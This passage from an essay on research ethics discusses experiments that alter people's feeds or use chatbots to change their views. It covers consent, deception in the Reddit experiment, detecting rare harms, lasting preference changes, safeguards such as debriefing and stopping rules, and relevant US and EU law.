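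Meyer and colleagues have better evidence from a scenario about a doctor choosing between two approved blood pressure drugs, called only "drug A" and "drug B". Participants had no reason to prefer either drug, but they still rated an experiment comparing the two much lower than giving every patient the same one. However, Dietvorst and colleagues point out that only the description of the experiment makes the doctor sound unsure of how to treat his patients.

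These studies show what people object to, but can't establish whether the objections are justified. The argument for testing also depends on what would have happened without the test. If a platform with a million users was about to give everyone a new feed, testing it on half of them spares the other half for a while and may reveal a reason to cancel it. If the platform had no such plans, the test exposes half a million people to a feed they would not otherwise have seen. The Reddit experiment is clearly the second kind of case, since nobody would have posted those comments without the study.

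### The argument for requiring consent

Consent seems more important when a researcher is trying to change people's preferences or emotions. A company that rearranges its feed to load faster might upset a few users by accident, but a researcher who hides cheerful posts to see whether people become gloomier has chosen the change because it may affect them. Users' experience could be the same in both cases, but the researcher has a specific reason to expect an effect, so it is harder for her to claim that she didn't need to ask for consent.

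Deception also stops people from protecting themselves. Forum members may give a rape survivor's testimony more weight than an abstract argument, and be less willing to challenge it. They can't discount an invented story if they don't know it is invented. The experiment may also harm people who didn't receive the comments, because members who learn of it may stop trusting real survivors. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect one another of being bots.

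In a large sample, even a rare harm is likely to affect someone. In the Facebook experiment, about 310,000 people in the two groups shown fewer emotional posts wrote something. If one in 10,000 had a serious reaction, that would be 31 people. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison with about 39,000 people per group, a quarter of the number in each of Facebook's groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.001, the smallest that the paper reports, it would need almost 16 million people per group.

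### When the change outlasts the study

Suppose a platform gives 50,000 people a new feed for seven weeks. They follow new accounts that keep showing them A after the study ends, so their stronger preference for A lasts. If the platform was going to launch the feed anyway, the study only made the change happen sooner. Otherwise, the study alone caused a lasting change in these people, and companies changing feeds all the time doesn't justify that.

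Consent is harder to obtain in this case too. Someone's agreement to use a different feed for seven weeks doesn't cover changes to her preferences that last for years. Researchers would have to warn her that the effects might last, although the study may be meant to find out how long they do. Her approval afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, since she may approve only because the feed has changed her, like Bob, who was happy to see conspiracy theories once the system had converted him. Her permission is therefore worth more if she gives it before the study.

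### Safeguards

Someone can agree to a class of studies without knowing the details of each. For example, a platform might ask users for permission to alter the topics in their feeds during the next year, for up to four weeks at a time, without saying when or how. This lets people refuse while keeping the treatment hidden, and researchers could use it for covert persuasion like that in Kalla's eight-week chatbot experiment. If only a tenth of users agree, a randomized comparison among them is still fair, but the result may not apply to the rest.

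Debriefing means explaining the study to participants afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends it for sensitive experiments where advance disclosure might distort the result, and suggests running these experiments on a website that the researchers control. A debriefing can correct false claims, but it may not reverse a change in preferences. Debriefing people immediately also makes lasting effects harder to measure, because a survey a month later will measure the effects of the treatment and the debriefing together. Delaying the debriefing until after that survey avoids this problem but leaves people deceived for another month.

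A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a study must end. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (Straub and Burton, 2025) describes an experiment that publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The corrections led these users to share more low-quality, partisan and toxic content. A stopping rule could have limited this damage, but small harms are hard to detect in small studies. With 1,000 people per group, for example, a rise in reported distress from 5% to 6% is about one standard error. Researchers can also let any distressed participant leave at once, which doesn't require a statistical test.

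An effect limit restricts how far a study may push people. Under the A/B user's fading rule, a feed that is 55% A can never push someone who starts with a lean of zero above 0.2. This guarantee depends on the transition model being accurate, and the researchers may be running the experiment to estimate that model. A gentler study also has to involve more people, because detecting an effect half as large equally well takes about four times as many participants.

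To check that a shift has faded, researchers must show that what remains is small, not just that it is statistically non-significant. Suppose they promise that no more than 0.05 standard deviations will remain on average. With 1,000 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.09, so they couldn't confirm that they had kept the promise even if they estimated the remaining shift at zero. With 10,000 per group, the margin is about 0.03. If the shift hasn't faded, they can offer people material that pushes in the opposite direction, but this would be another attempt to change them.

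Researchers can also randomly assign people to less influence, for example by paying them to use their phones less or to give up AI assistants for two weeks. These studies are usually easier to justify because they reduce people's exposure to a system that already affects them. However, showing people less of something isn't automatically safe, since the Facebook experiment only hid posts.

Straub and Burton propose that small groups of users try out an intervention first, and that randomly chosen juries of users review planned experiments. They want these groups to advise ethics committees, which would keep the final decision. A jury could have warned the Zurich researchers how forum members would react, but its approval wouldn't mean that each member had consented.

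### What the law requires

In the United States, the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. It lets an ethics committee waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver, and won't harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable private information, researchers must also show that they couldn't practicably do it without using the information in identifiable form. When appropriate, they must give participants further information afterwards. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of ordinary life, so the standard could weaken as ordinary feeds become more manipulative.

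The Common Rule also exempts some brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part, but only if a significant, lasting adverse effect is unlikely. If the experiment involves deception, participants must agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them about its nature or purpose. Accepting a website's general terms doesn't count as agreeing to this. Companies that fund their own research are mostly outside these rules, as Facebook was.

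Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain harmful ways. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, intentionally or not, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Changing what someone wants is therefore not enough on its own to break the law, and a regulator would need evidence of what that person would have decided without the system. The act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but this exemption may not cover an experiment that uses a commercial chatbot.

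The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to study influence, which is to use data from experiments that companies have already run, without influencing anyone else. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks, such as risks to elections or mental health. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 list the results of companies' own A/B tests among the data that researchers may request. National regulators approve the applications, and researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The act doesn't oblige platforms to run new experiments.
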